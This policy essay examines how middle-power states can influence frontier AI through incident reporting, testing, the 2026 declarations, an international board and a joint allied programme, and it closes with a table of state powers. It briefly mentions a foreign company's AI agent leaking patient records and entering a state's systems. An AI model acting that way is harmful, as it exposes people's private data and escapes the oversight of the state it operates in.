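The laws of most countries leave the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of places that host no frontier developer. Where these places require incident reports, they mostly do so through older laws on other subjects, which apply to the organisations that use AI. For example, a hospital might have to report a leak of patients' records, while the foreign company whose agent caused the leak would not.

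Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of California's and the EU's rules on AI incidents. It found gaps in these rules too, including no requirement to report near misses.

Testing by a separate country wouldn't close this gap. Developers would need a direct duty to the affected state, such as telling it within three days of discovering that an agent had entered its systems. Australia could write that duty into its contracts with OpenAI without waiting for a treaty, although such contracts would cover only the companies Australia buys from.

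### Can outsiders influence how models are made?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers can't steer frontier development and should stop trying. They usually try to do this by setting conditions for selling in their markets, as the EU did with privacy law. He thinks this works only while few politicians are paying attention. AI is now a major political subject, and the American government watches for foreign rules that constrain its companies. If a European rule became burdensome enough, a developer could ask it to retaliate.

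Leicht is even more doubtful about international agreements, because he sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate what it does on AI. He credits one plan, by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, with admitting that real pressure would require middle powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. But he thinks such a coalition would collapse because each member would gain so much by leaving.

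He thinks the attempt also has drawbacks, because governments distrust advisers who would use the nation's limited leverage for the good of the world, and American voters resent foreign control. He wants safety experts to help middle powers defend themselves against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, prepare for job losses, and avoid conflicts over who has the best AI. He concedes that a middle power in a strong position might one day influence AI development again.

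People who argue that testing gives a country influence can accept much of this. AISI doesn't force anyone to work with it, and developers cooperate partly because its work is useful to them. CEPA points out that AISI also publishes its testing software, which lets other institutes adopt its methods. Schwab and colleagues report a related argument that voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests, common standards and market expectations that companies find hard to ignore.

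Whether joint rules can do more depends partly on what a developer has to change to comply. If Europe requires only extra documents, a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the paperwork for Europe alone. If it requires a safer model, the company would have to either maintain a separate European version or give everyone the safer one. Schwab and colleagues cite one author who expects the first outcome for most AI, with frontier models a possible exception. Another thinks the EU's code of practice already applies to the model itself, which would make it a global baseline for the companies that sign.

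The counts in their own study support Leicht's doubts more than his critics' hopes. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas the researchers examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 per cent of the provisions are binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost all the evaluation bodies lack the power to act on their findings.

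Schwab and colleagues reply that countries can fix many of these gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. They are right about some tasks. Canada, for example, could let its own institute block a model from government use after a bad test result. The block would apply only in Canada, but if several governments publicly refused the model at once, the developer would lose sales and be embarrassed.

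Outside findings have the most effect when someone with control acts on them, as the US government did with Amazon's findings about Fable. A British finding could have the same effect, but the US government or the company would still decide how to respond.

### What the new declarations bind anyone to do

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for stricter control of frontier models. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that could set standards and check compliance.

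The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The statement therefore lacked the support of the two countries that train the leading models and of the country with the best-known testing institute. It calls for mandatory tests but is not binding.

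Some developers joined governments in signing the Paris declaration of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories, along with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Global News also names Japan, which is not on that list. The American and British governments and Google are not on it either, but the declaration remains open to new signatories.

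Signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing models and to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised more information sharing and "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. If such a system had been working in June, Australia might have heard about the Medicare files much sooner.

The declaration isn't binding, however. It commits signatories to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so its strength depends on those authorities. Most of the frontier companies that signed train their models in the United States, where testing is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News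 that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to enforce it.

Canada has also suggested a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which countries coordinate their financial rules. BetaKit describes its purpose as regulating AI models internationally, but the board it is modelled on can't impose binding rules on its members. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the new body might be created through the G7 or G20. It has no agreed members or powers yet.

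To have real force, a board would need powers like those in Belfield's older plan. An international agency would check each country's AI rules, and countries without its approval couldn't import advanced chips. In principle, this could restrict even the United States, which gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. But Taiwan depends on American protection, so the agency would find it much easier to discipline Canada than the United States, where most frontier training happens.

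Of the measures US allies have adopted, the EU's AI Act comes closest to binding developers. The Commission began enforcing it this year, and its tech commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told BetaKit that the lack of such rules elsewhere was the problem. If Leicht is right, the Act's real test will come when it forces an American company to delay or change a model.

### Would a joint programme slow the race?

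A joint programme would give allies control over a developer, which they can't get from testing agreements. The members could insist on tests during training and pause a run that went wrong. That would support the Blueprint's promise of reliable AI. But their control would cover only the programme's own model, and the same governments would be paying for the model and judging its safety. It would be better if a country outside the programme did the testing. In Leicht's version, that country could be Britain, which he doesn't expect to join at the start.

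The effect on other developers depends on whether the programme replaces competitors or adds one. Suppose a company wants to delay a release by a week for more tests, and each of its four rivals has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a better model that week. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent.

A fifth rival raises it to 41 per cent. If two of the four merge instead, it falls to 27 per cent, and the company has less reason to skip the tests.

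Belfield ranks an allied project highly on safety and on avoiding rivalry. This is plausible for his American-led version, because leading American companies might eventually stop training models separately. But they would have to agree to stop, and until they did, the project would be one more developer competing for chips and researchers. China might also respond to a huge allied project by building a larger one.

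Without the United States, the programme would probably add a frontier competitor, because Mistral and Cohere, the firms it might absorb, are not at the frontier. Leicht reports that many safety advocates have hesitated to support European training because it would add a competitor. He calls that a bad reason and prefers the economic objection.

The programme would add little pressure while it remained several months behind, because the leaders would have little to fear from it. The pressure would grow if the programme caught up. If the programme's model stayed useful for only three months, each month of extra testing would use up a third of that time. Public ownership removes the need to please shareholders, but the ministers who had defended the programme's cost would be impatient too.

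A joint programme without the United States is therefore hard to justify as a way to slow the race. Allies that mainly want safer American models would get more from secure testing access and a duty to report incidents. The table uses the United States, Norway, Britain and Australia as examples to show what each country could do today.

| Power | Developer's state (United States) | Host state (Norway) | Testing state (Britain) | User state (Australia) |
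|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes, and it can ask companies to keep others waiting | Only by invitation | Yes, while the developer and Washington allow it | Only by invitation |
| Change how a company trains | Through laws or orders, though it mostly relies on voluntary promises | No | Only by publishing findings and giving advice | Very little alone; the EU can set conditions for its large market |
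| Monitor use | Can demand records from the company | Yes, if a local company runs the service | Can check the company's monitoring by invitation | Only use by its own public bodies |
| Learn of incidents | Can require reports from the company | What happens at its own sites, and whatever the contract requires | What happens in its own tests, and whatever the company shares | Often only when someone tells it |
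| Stop a training run | Has authority over the company and its main sites | Only the part that runs on its soil | No | No |
| Stop use | Worldwide, as in June 2026 | In data centres on its soil | Only within Britain | Only within Australia |
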